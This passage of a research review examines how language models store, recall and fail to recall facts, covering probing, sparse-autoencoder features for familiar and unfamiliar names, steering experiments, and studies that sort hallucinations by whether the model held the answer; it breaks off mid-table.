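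Their conclusion about model size is less convincing. In the Gemma 3 family, recall failures grew from 13% of all facts for the smallest model to 32% for the largest, and they infer that larger models store more without necessarily recalling better. But a fact counts as a recall failure only if the model has encoded it, so a model that encodes more facts has more it can fail to recall. As a share of encoded facts, direct recall rose from about 6% to 47%, so the larger models were better at both storing and recalling facts.

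### How thinking helps with a simple fact

In models trained to reason before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models encoded but did not directly know. It recovered no more than about 20% of the facts they did not encode. The benefit of thinking is surprising because questions such as which club Oasis first played in don't require a chain of deductions.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that one is right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, or it might help the model retrieve the fact itself. Greater variety cannot be the main explanation, because the models trained to reason became right more consistently when they thought. Inference is harder to rule out, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. Calderon and colleagues favour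 retrieval as the simpler explanation for single facts. They also found that the Gemma 3 models, which were prompted but not trained to reason, got more facts right at least once but became less consistent.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single repetition helped less, so the model benefits from the extra computation it performs while processing more tokens. The benefit levelled off with longer text, and on the first set it declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

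The content of the reasoning also matters. Without thinking, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then switched thinking off and gave it the facts from its reasoning, without the statement that revealed the answer. It again named Birendra, but when given filler text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Recalling the neighbouring facts apparently made the missing one easier to retrieve.

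This can fail because the model may invent the neighbouring facts. On the harder set of questions, 41.4% of final answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably account for part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. A model that reasons to recall something inside its boundary may therefore make claims outside that boundary in its reasoning.

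Current models may not use thinking as well as they could to recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved gpt-oss-20B's results on two sets of factual questions by a little over one percentage point, even though the model already reasons before answering. The same instruction did not help it with mathematics. So what a model can recall by thinking depends partly on how well it has learned to think about facts, and later training could change that without teaching it new facts.

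### Answers that rank first but never appear

A fact might be stored even if no prompt brings it out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, test for this by asking whether information in the model ranks right answers above wrong ones. For a question q, they take every pair that consists of a right answer a and a plausible wrong answer ã. Given a scoring method S, the model's degree of knowledge is

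K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs)

K works like an AUROC within a single question. The full definition also averages over different wordings, but the experiments use one wording per question. A strict version, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

An *external* score uses only the probabilities of the model's output. Examples are the probability of generating the answer and P(True), the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An *internal* score can use the model's activations; here, a linear probe reads them. If the internal score gives a higher K than every external score, the model has *hidden knowledge*. In the table's example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine.

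| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Only the probe ranks the right answer higher in all eight, so K* is 1 for the probe and 0 for the other scores. A person who saw only the model's usual answer, "BMW", would conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

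Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and added the gold answer if it was missing. For every model and kind of question, the probe gave a higher average K than any external score. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

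In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced the gold answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, including that no correct answer had appeared in any wording. A tester who relied on repeated sampling would label these facts unknown, even after drawing as many answers as was practical.

Ranking an answer first is a modest kind of knowledge. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, and K* would be the same if the score were 0.07. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned the answers to these, but it may have learned what a plausible manufacturer or author looks like. It would be useful to add a wrong answer that the model had also never produced and see how often the probe ranked it first.

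Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most "hidden" knowledge is visible in the output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 conclusions to check, half of which did not follow from the premises. It answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" alone achieved 0.887. This difference varied with validity, but the "yes" score was always higher, so the answer never changed. Correcting this bias with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage in AUROC was only 0.008.

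This explains less of the gap in *Inside-Out* than it might seem. K depends only on the order of the scores, so an equal lean towards "True" for every answer wouldn't change it. The probe also beat P(True). However, the definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat *every* external score, and the experiments compared it with only three. A better prompt for checking answers might close more of the gap. The tasks also differ, since checking a conclusion against premises in the prompt doesn't require recall.

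### Supplying the first token

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models fail because they start their answers wrongly. The study began each response with the first token of the gold answer and let the model finish it. It covered 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion weights. The main results exclude one-token answers, since the first token would be the whole answer. Supplying the first token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions, depending on the model. A random first token made every model less accurate.

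But a correct cue also gives information. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without having known it. Sok and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong starts in four of the models, using questions where the right start was not among the model's likely first tokens. They paired questions that had the same type of answer, such as a person or a place, and tested each question with its own start and with its partner's, which was wrong but about equally probable.

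Right and wrong starts changed the model's answer at similar rates (74% and 78% in Llama 3.1 8B), so a changed answer is not evidence of knowledge. But the models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60–67% of the questions, where chance would be 50%. This would happen if stored information favoured the right start in 20–33% of the questions and chance decided the rest. The result is good evidence that the weights hold some information about some of these facts, but it supports a much smaller share of hidden facts than the number of corrected errors suggests.

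Sok and colleagues add that the models often reached, through their own reasoning, the answers that the cue recovered. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of 16 sampled attempts with reasoning was right for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. They treat this as a sign that the model encodes the fact, a criterion they attribute to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues exclude thinking from their test of encoding because a model that reasons may infer or guess the answer.

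The cue comes from the gold answer, so it cannot correct errors in ordinary use. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose by its own confidence, it gained little, because it usually continued its original wrong start more confidently than the right one. The comparison with words on the tip of the tongue is therefore loose. Even in people, tip-of-the-tongue states account for only a minority of cases where someone can recognise a word but not recall it, according to *Knowing Without Naming* (2026).

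### Missing or out of reach?

Aijaz and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the facts in their Arabic map, arguing that the unknown ones are missing from the models and not merely hard to extract. Their reasons are that the models failed all eight attempts at nearly all of these facts, and that a linear probe can tell unknown facts from known ones before the model answers.

Neither reason is conclusive. A model that gives the right answer 1% of the time will miss it in all eight attempts 92% of the time, and *Inside-Out* found answers that ranked first but did not appear in 1,000 attempts. The probe learned to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and it would succeed whether the model lacked the fact or had stored it but could not recall it. Aijaz and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the gap is real "for any practical purpose", whether it lies in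 storage or in extraction.

Three differences between the studies help reconcile their results. Aijaz and colleagues tested open models with 8 to 120 billion weights, while Calderon and colleagues found near-complete encoding in GPT-5 and Gemini 3. WikiProfile covers relatively prominent facts, whereas the Arabic map consists mostly of obscure ones. Aijaz and colleagues asked each question without context, while Calderon and colleagues supplied the opening of the article. Even with this help, Gemma 3 12B neither encoded nor knew 35% of the facts in WikiProfile, so a model of similar size would probably lack far more of the Arabic ones.

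The small gain from thinking also suggests that most of the Arabic facts Gemma-4-12B failed to recall are missing from the model. Thinking raised the share of facts it knew by only 2.5 percentage points. In WikiProfile, prompting Gemma 3 12B to reason recovered about 18% of the facts that model encoded but did not directly know. If thinking worked equally well for Gemma-4-12B, about 14% of the Arabic facts would be stored but not recalled. If it recovered 40%, as in the stronger models, the figure would be about 6%. These estimates are rough because the two studies define "known" differently and thinking may work less well for very obscure facts.

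It can therefore be true both that small and medium-sized models lack most obscure facts and that the strongest models store most of the prominent facts they fail to recall. Nobody has shown whether the strongest models lack most obscure facts or store most of the ones they fail to recall. Researchers could test this by applying the encoding prompts to the Arabic facts, since each comes from a known article.

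### Which boundary a wrong answer crosses

If a model has stored a fact but cannot recall it, the tester's choice of boundary determines whether a wrong answer counts as hallucination. The profiles show what percentage of the facts in WikiProfile lies outside each candidate boundary.

| To be inside, the model must | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| encode the fact | 1.9 | 4.8 | 23.6 | 57.1 |
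| know it, with or without thinking | 12.5 | 16.2 | 54.7 | 85.6 |
| know it without thinking | 27.8 | 38.4 | 63.8 | 89.6 |

For GPT-5, eight times as many facts lie outside the narrowest boundary as outside the widest, compared with about 1.6 times as many for Gemma 3 4B. How the boundary is defined matters most for the strongest models, because they have stored most of the facts they get wrong.

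The epistemic boundary has to depend on whether a model learned what it needed to answer a question, regardless of the answer it gave. An encoded fact therefore lies inside the boundary, and if GPT-5 has stored the Boardwalk as the answer but names another club, it makes an ordinary error. The stored fact gives it no grounds to name the other club, but every wrong answer lacks grounds in this sense. If that were enough to make an answer a hallucination, every factual error would be one.

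This verdict is more useful for some facts than for others. If the model can recall a fact by thinking, calling the error ordinary suggests the right remedy, which is to let it think. If the model recalls the fact only when given the opening of the source article, a user who has the article can read the answer there. And if a probe ranks the answer first but the model never produces it, the user can't get the fact in any normal conversation, and "I don't know" would be the better reply. Anyone who counts hallucinations should therefore state whether they place the boundary at encoding or at recall, and whether the model could think before answering.

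The "inference without encoding" profile raises a similar problem for right answers, because it does not separate inference from lucky guesses. A model might work out the Boardwalk from what it knows about Manchester's clubs, which gives it some grounds for its answer, or it might pick a famous club at random and happen to be right. WikiProfile also does not record how confident the models were, so it cannot show whether they could have noticed that recall had failed.

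## Signals inside the network: how a model registers a familiar name

WikiProfile shows that a model can fail to recall something it has stored, but it doesn't show whether the model's internal state reflects the failure. To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some internal state that differs between questions inside and outside its epistemic boundary. The probes described earlier can predict from activations whether a model will answer correctly, but this doesn't show that the model uses the same information. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

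### Finding a feature and switching it on

A model processes each token in a series of layers, and at each layer the activations form a long list of numbers. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, but particular combinations of them, called *directions*, often do. To find these, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild each list x from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

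x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction, each a is the strength of that direction in x, and b is a constant. Nearly all the strengths are zero. One autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, uses 50 of its 32,768 directions to describe a list of 2,048 numbers. Each direction in the dictionary is called a *feature*, and it is *active* when its strength is above zero. Researchers name a feature after the text that activates it, so the name is an interpretation.

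An experimenter can switch a feature on by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of its direction to x while the model runs. They can disable the feature by editing the weights so that no part of the model can add anything to x in that direction.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested whether Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B could supply facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. They acknowledge that lucky guesses and failures of recall could still produce wrong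 labels.

They then scored each feature by the share of unknown names that activated it minus the share of known names that did. A feature active on 90% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.8 for players. To find a feature that worked for all four kinds of name, they chose the one with the highest minimum score across them. They found a feature for known names the same way. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated the known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name feature.

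Steering showed that these features affect behaviour. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B declined some of 100 questions about unknown names. With the unknown-name feature switched on, it declined almost all of them, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Disabling the feature made refusals much rarer. Switching on the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and in Llama the known-name feature did not reduce refusals at all.

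The autoencoders were trained on base models, yet their features also affected refusals in the chat versions. Post-training therefore seems to have linked refusal to a signal that pretraining had already produced. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, which allows for such a signal in a base model.

The features also affect recall. Some *attention heads*, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones, retrieve facts about a name. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads drew more on known names than on unknown ones. Switching on the unknown-name feature made the heads draw less on a name even when it was known.

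Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.07) between the features' activity and how predictable each token was in ordinary web text, which suggests the features don't just register unusual strings of letters. However, the unknown-name feature missed many songs the models were unlikely to know. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, it was active for 53% of titles in Gemma 2 2B and 76% in Llama. The strength of the steering is also a reason for caution, since it was about twice the overall size of the activations. At even higher strengths, the model produced nonsense, so strong steering can create states that would never arise in normal use.

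### Three names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They mapped which features strengthen or suppress others on a given prompt, then tested those links by steering the features.

The first test used an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no record of him. When it declined, a group of "can't answer" features was active. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names increase the group's activation further.

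Michael Jordan's name activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical".

The third name was Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. When asked to name one of his papers, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name activated the recognition features, though less strongly than Jordan's, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers turned the recognition features down far enough, the model declined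 to name a paper by Karpathy.

The internal signal responded to the name, although the question was about a paper. A model can recognise someone who appears in thousands of pages and still lack the fact a user wants, so the signal can indicate that a question is inside the boundary when it is outside. The example doesn't fully establish that this happened, because the researchers did not report testing whether the model had stored the title of any Karpathy paper. If the model had stored one, its answer was an ordinary error under the definition of the epistemic boundary.

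The circuit is only part of the explanation. Switching on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers also selected prompts on which their method had worked.

### Familiar athletes, wrong answers

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured recognition and knowledge using the same names. Brzezinka asked four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, "Who is …?" about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Linear probes read each model's activations before it began to answer. A language model then judged five sampled answers about each famous athlete.

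| Model size (billions of weights) | Probe AUROC, famous vs invented | Famous athletes with five correct answers, strict judging | The same, lenient judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but under strict judging it did not describe any famous athlete correctly in all five attempts. In a typical error, it correctly identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but credited him with a world championship he never won. The strict judge also rejected some answers only because they were cut off, so the results from lenient judging, which show the same pattern, are probably fairer.

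The probes separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, so the odd form of invented names cannot alone explain the result. Form does play some part, because the probes also separated obscure athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91, even though the models presumably knew little about either group.

The models barely used this information. They gave 2,520 answers, two thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, and declined only twice. A clear internal signal therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain.

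Signals about particular facts are weaker. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) also reports directions that indicate whether a model is about to recall a specific fact correctly. Brzezinka's probes for separating right from wrong answers about the famous athletes scored from 0.58, no better than chance, to 0.93, but there were too few athletes to draw a conclusion. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true.

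Recognizing names would also help little with other questions outside the boundary. The Summer Olympics are familiar to every model, including one whose training ended too early to include results from the latest Games. The same problem arises when a document about a familiar company lacks the requested value. This may partly explain why scores on invented entities barely predicted scores on missing values in the tests by Şenol and colleagues.

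### When answering is the default

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found a different pattern in Qwen3-1.7B. Of 784 questions, the model got 235 right, got 402 wrong and declined 147. Every question it declined was about something after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions mentioned a year. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts and got about two thirds of them wrong.

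A probe that read the activations just before the first word of the answer could distinguish upcoming refusals from wrong answers. It was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best predictor based on the question alone. The gap was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise.

Kazei then steered Qwen3-1.7B along the probe's direction on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. At a strength slightly below the size of the activations, 97% of the answers began with the model's usual refusal wording, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% ended as refusals. The rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. Steering the other way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct. The direction therefore controls how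 an answer begins and has little effect on whether the model has the fact.

Kazei also searched the autoencoder's dictionary for a feature that marks wrong answers and found none. In this model, attempting an answer appears to be the default and declining requires a special signal, which is the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama 3.2 3B behaves more like Claude. When it failed to answer a question about later events correctly, it had declined to answer 97.5% of the time.

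Kazei attributes the difference to post-training. Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and the Qwen3 report describes nothing similar. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training the same base model with and without this step. The missing feature is also weak evidence, because the autoencoder captured only about half the variation in the activations.

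Llama's activations also contained more information about whether an answer would be right. On PopQA, a public set of factual questions, the probe outperformed the question text by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. A Qwen model larger than Llama reached only 5.8, so size doesn't explain the difference. How well a model represents its boundary may depend on its family and training. All the open models in these experiments have at most 11 billion weights, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has several successors, so the results may not apply to current large models.

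### The argument that ignorance leaves no trace

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, deny that language models have any internal epistemic boundary. They dispute the claim by Kalai and colleagues that better scoring would teach models to abstain. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, learns which tokens tend to occur together. On their account, it doesn't represent facts, so it cannot register that a fact is missing or distinguish missing information from a rare pattern. They also argue that where the training text is sparse, the model has only a weak signal for how to continue, and it produces something plausible because it must always output a next token. They write that "I do not know" has "no internal correlate" in a transformer and is only a phrase the model reproduces in contexts like those where it learned it.

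Some of the experiments support this. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed plain text about Batkin by naming a sport, and learned to decline only in post-training. Qwen3-1.7B declined only questions about recent events, as if a date had triggered a learned phrase.

The claim that ignorance has no internal correlate is nevertheless too strong. In Gemma 2 2B, the same prompt led to an answer or a refusal depending on one direction in the activations, so the prompt's wording cannot alone determine whether the model refuses. That direction was active mainly on names the model could give no correct facts about. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that it reflects sparse training text rather than ignorance. But for a closed-book question, the epistemic boundary depends on what the model learned from that text, so a signal of sparse text is imperfect evidence of ignorance. Their argument is stronger when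 the model lacks a fact about a familiar name, because text about the name is plentiful and the gap is harder to detect.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's own evidence comes from a *Licensing Oracle*, a program that checks each answer against a structured database and blocks any it cannot confirm. On questions about American rivers and about philosophers, every answer that passed was correct. This supports using outside checks where a suitable database exists, but it reveals little about the model, because a filter with the right answers would work regardless of what the activations contain. They add that prompting and further training did not stop the false answers. However, GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA suggest that training can still greatly improve abstention.

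### What a user can see

An internal signal helps users only if it changes the model's answer or users can read the signal themselves. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it favoured "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports a worse mismatch in four open models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The models were asked 200 questions, half of them answerable and half about such things as fictional diseases and nonexistent people. Their stated confidence had an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36, so they were usually *more* confident when they were wrong. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities was a better signal, with an AUC of 0.757. Entropy is computed from the output probabilities rather than the activations, but a user who sees only the text has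 access to neither.

Mason and Anand also offer a proof that text alone is not enough. Suppose a user asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, and in world B it does not. They call a model honest if it gives the right answer in A and abstains in B, each with probability at least 1 − ε. The model receives the same question in both worlds, so its probabilities of answering and abstaining are the same in both. If ε is 0.1, an honest model would have to give the answer at least 90% of the time and abstain at least 90% of the time, which is impossible.

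The proof is valid, but its definition of honesty requires a model to answer every question that has an answer. A model that has no information about the study and reports this in both worlds counts as dishonest in world A, even though it stayed within its epistemic boundary. The proof also assumes the same model in both worlds. If the study existed and the training data covered it, the model's weights and answer could differ.

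A second proof concerns a supervisor who lacks the resources to check an answer. Such a supervisor must give the same reward to a true answer and an equally plausible invention, so a model cannot learn from the reward to tell them apart. This is a problem for monitoring a deployed model. During training, however, developers can use questions whose answers they have already checked, a case that Mason and Anand leave out.

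Entropy is useful mainly for choosing which answers to check. Without checks, 75.8% of responses were acceptable, meaning they were either correct or appropriate abstentions. Checking the 30% ranked most suspicious by entropy, and replacing invented answers with abstentions, raised this to 90.2%. Choosing which answers to check by length instead raised it to 87.6%, so entropy had only a modest advantage over length. In five other models, with up to 671 billion weights, a rougher version of the measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.88.

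Entropy was misleading for citations, because it was lower when the models produced invented references than when they produced real ones. It also tends to be low when a model has learned to say "I don't know", so an appropriate abstention looks the same as a confident right answer.

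## Wrong answers despite knowing: two tests that sort errors by cause

A model can answer wrongly because it lacks a fact or because it fails to use a fact it has. Its activations give some clue to the cause, but the clues vary between model families and users can't read them. Two studies instead sort errors by checking whether the model can answer the same question correctly under other conditions. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, start with questions that a model reliably answers correctly and look for harmless changes to the prompt that make it fail. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, start with questions that a model gets wrong and look for a change that makes it answer correctly.

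### Making a model fail on what it knows

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) had already separated errors where the model doesn't hold the right answer in its weights from errors where it does. *HACK* develops this distinction into a procedure. Both papers call any factually wrong answer a hallucination.

Simhi and colleagues first tested what Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B knew, using closed-book questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google. They showed each model three solved examples before each question, then collected one greedy answer and five sampled ones. They counted a fact as known to the model if all six answers matched the gold answer, and as unknown if none did. They set the remaining questions aside.

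On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B got 66.0% of the questions right every time and 30.6% wrong every time, so only 3.4% fell in between. In the earlier tests by Gekhman and colleagues, 40% of the facts fell into the two middle categories. Those tests used different models and facts, but they also used ten different prompts, while *HACK* used a single format and a low temperature, which gives answers little room to vary. Six wrong answers are therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't know a fact, although six right answers are good evidence that it does.

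Next, Simhi and colleagues put the known questions into four kinds of new prompts. "Truthful" prompts asked for accuracy, and "persona" prompts imitated a particular kind of speaker, such as a hesitant one. The "Alice and Bob" prompt told a story about a weak student who only needs to pass a test, and it included deliberate typos. "Realistic" prompts were ordinary requests for help or carefully written instructions, and human annotators judged them neutral. The table shows how often the three models got a known question wrong.

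| Prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, knew that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but it answered "Arctic fox" when prompted to "create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate".

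The story about the weak student caused only slightly more errors than the neutral prompts, so the content of the prompts seems to matter less than the fact that they changed. All four kinds of new prompt contained one solved example instead of three, and this alone may have caused some of the errors.

Errors of this kind were a small part of the total. With a realistic prompt, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 5.2% of the TriviaQA questions it knew, or 3.4% of all the questions. If it also failed on every question it had never answered correctly, about one error in ten occurred despite knowledge. On Natural Questions, where it knew much less, the share was about one in twenty.

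The errors also depended on the model. On questions that two models both knew, their errors overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.09 to 0.16. Unrelated errors at these rates would give about 0.03 to 0.05, so some questions are harder for every model, but most errors are not due to the question alone.

### Steering as a check on the labels

To check that the two groups of errors really differ, Simhi and colleagues steered the models' activations towards those that accompany right answers. Let F be the average activation for right answers and H the average for wrong ones. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces its activation E with

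E′ = E + α(F − H)

where α sets the strength. They did this in the 48 attention heads that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Steering adds no facts about the question, so it should correct an error only if the model already holds the answer.

Steering corrected up to 22% of the errors made despite knowledge but less than 8% of those the study attributes to ignorance. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the first kind and 5–7% of the second, and the gap appeared for every model and kind of prompt, so the labels reflect a real difference between the errors.

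However, the steering test may not separate facts a model has from facts it lacks. If a model gave the right answer six times out of six before the prompt changed, that answer is probably still almost as likely as the wrong one, and a small adjustment can restore it. A fact that the model has stored but doesn't recall might need a much larger adjustment, so steering would fail there just as it does when the model lacks the fact. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that models can encode facts they consistently fail to produce. The test therefore supports a division between facts the model can easily be steered to produce and all others.

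### Certain, wrong and able to answer

*HACK* then crosses knowledge with certainty, which gives four categories of wrong answer.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model does not know the answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Certainty here means intrinsic confidence, not wording. An answer in the "informed hedging" category need not contain any sign of doubt, despite the name.

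Simhi and colleagues focus on certainty misalignment. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were on the certain side of the cut-off.

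For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, 17.6% of wrong answers to questions it knew were certain when measured by first-token probability. Multiplying this by the share of questions it knew and by its error rate on them shows that such certain errors occurred on about 0.6% of all questions. The percentage of these wrong answers that count as certain also depends on the measure. On Natural Questions, it was 39.6% for Mistral by first-token probability but 20.0% by semantic entropy.

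No measure of certainty separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so some errors will count as certain wherever the cut-off is set. Simhi and colleagues tested whether these certain errors were just noise by comparing them across different realistic prompts. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the certain errors under two sets of prompts overlapped by 40.6% on average, compared with 13.6% for random selections of errors. So the same questions tend to produce certain errors even when the prompt changes.

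Post-training seems to make the problem worse. In the base version of Mistral, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

Methods that abstain when certainty is low caught few of these errors, because the study selected them for their high certainty. Linear probes did better, and training them on more of these errors improved them by a further 1 to 5 percentage points.

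### Errors that nobody provoked

Simhi and colleagues induced the errors they studied, which they name as their main limitation. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied errors on unmodified questions. At the point where a model began its answer, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could start the right answer, such as "Saint" and "St" for St Basil's Cathedral. In nine instruction-trained models, this total was at least 0.2 for 16–47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size.

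Much of this is weak evidence of knowledge, because in about 80% of these cases the model began with a suitable token and then continued wrongly. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", a high probability for "Adam" reveals little about whether the model associated the question with Smith. The stricter cases, where the model put substantial probability on a correct first token but produced a different one, made up 3–10% of all errors.

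*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) provides evidence from larger models. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two candidates, then adds a fact that rules one out. In the paper's illustration, the model must choose between Einstein and Fermi as the physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity. The model also had to supply the relevant fact about each candidate in separate closed-book questions.

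GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning level, chose the wrong scientist 10.3% of the time. In 53% of these errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning level, this share ranged from 36% to 80%. When the prompt included both candidates' profiles, six of the eight made no errors.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest shares, mainly because it answered both separate questions correctly about 97% of the time. It had so few gaps in its knowledge that most of its errors occurred where it knew the facts, even though its error rate was much lower there (2–3%) than elsewhere (19–27%). A high share of errors despite knowledge can therefore be a sign of a well-informed model.

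Hu and colleagues suggest that common associations in the training text override the decisive fact. Their data rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that models prefer famous names, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous. They did not examine the training text, so the cause is still unknown. These errors are hard to detect from a model's answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.52 on questions where the model knew both facts.

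### What 91 papers count

Kim and colleagues first audited how researchers use the word "hallucination". They collected all 91 papers on text models with the word in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and sorted them by the definition each used.

| A hallucination is | Share of papers |
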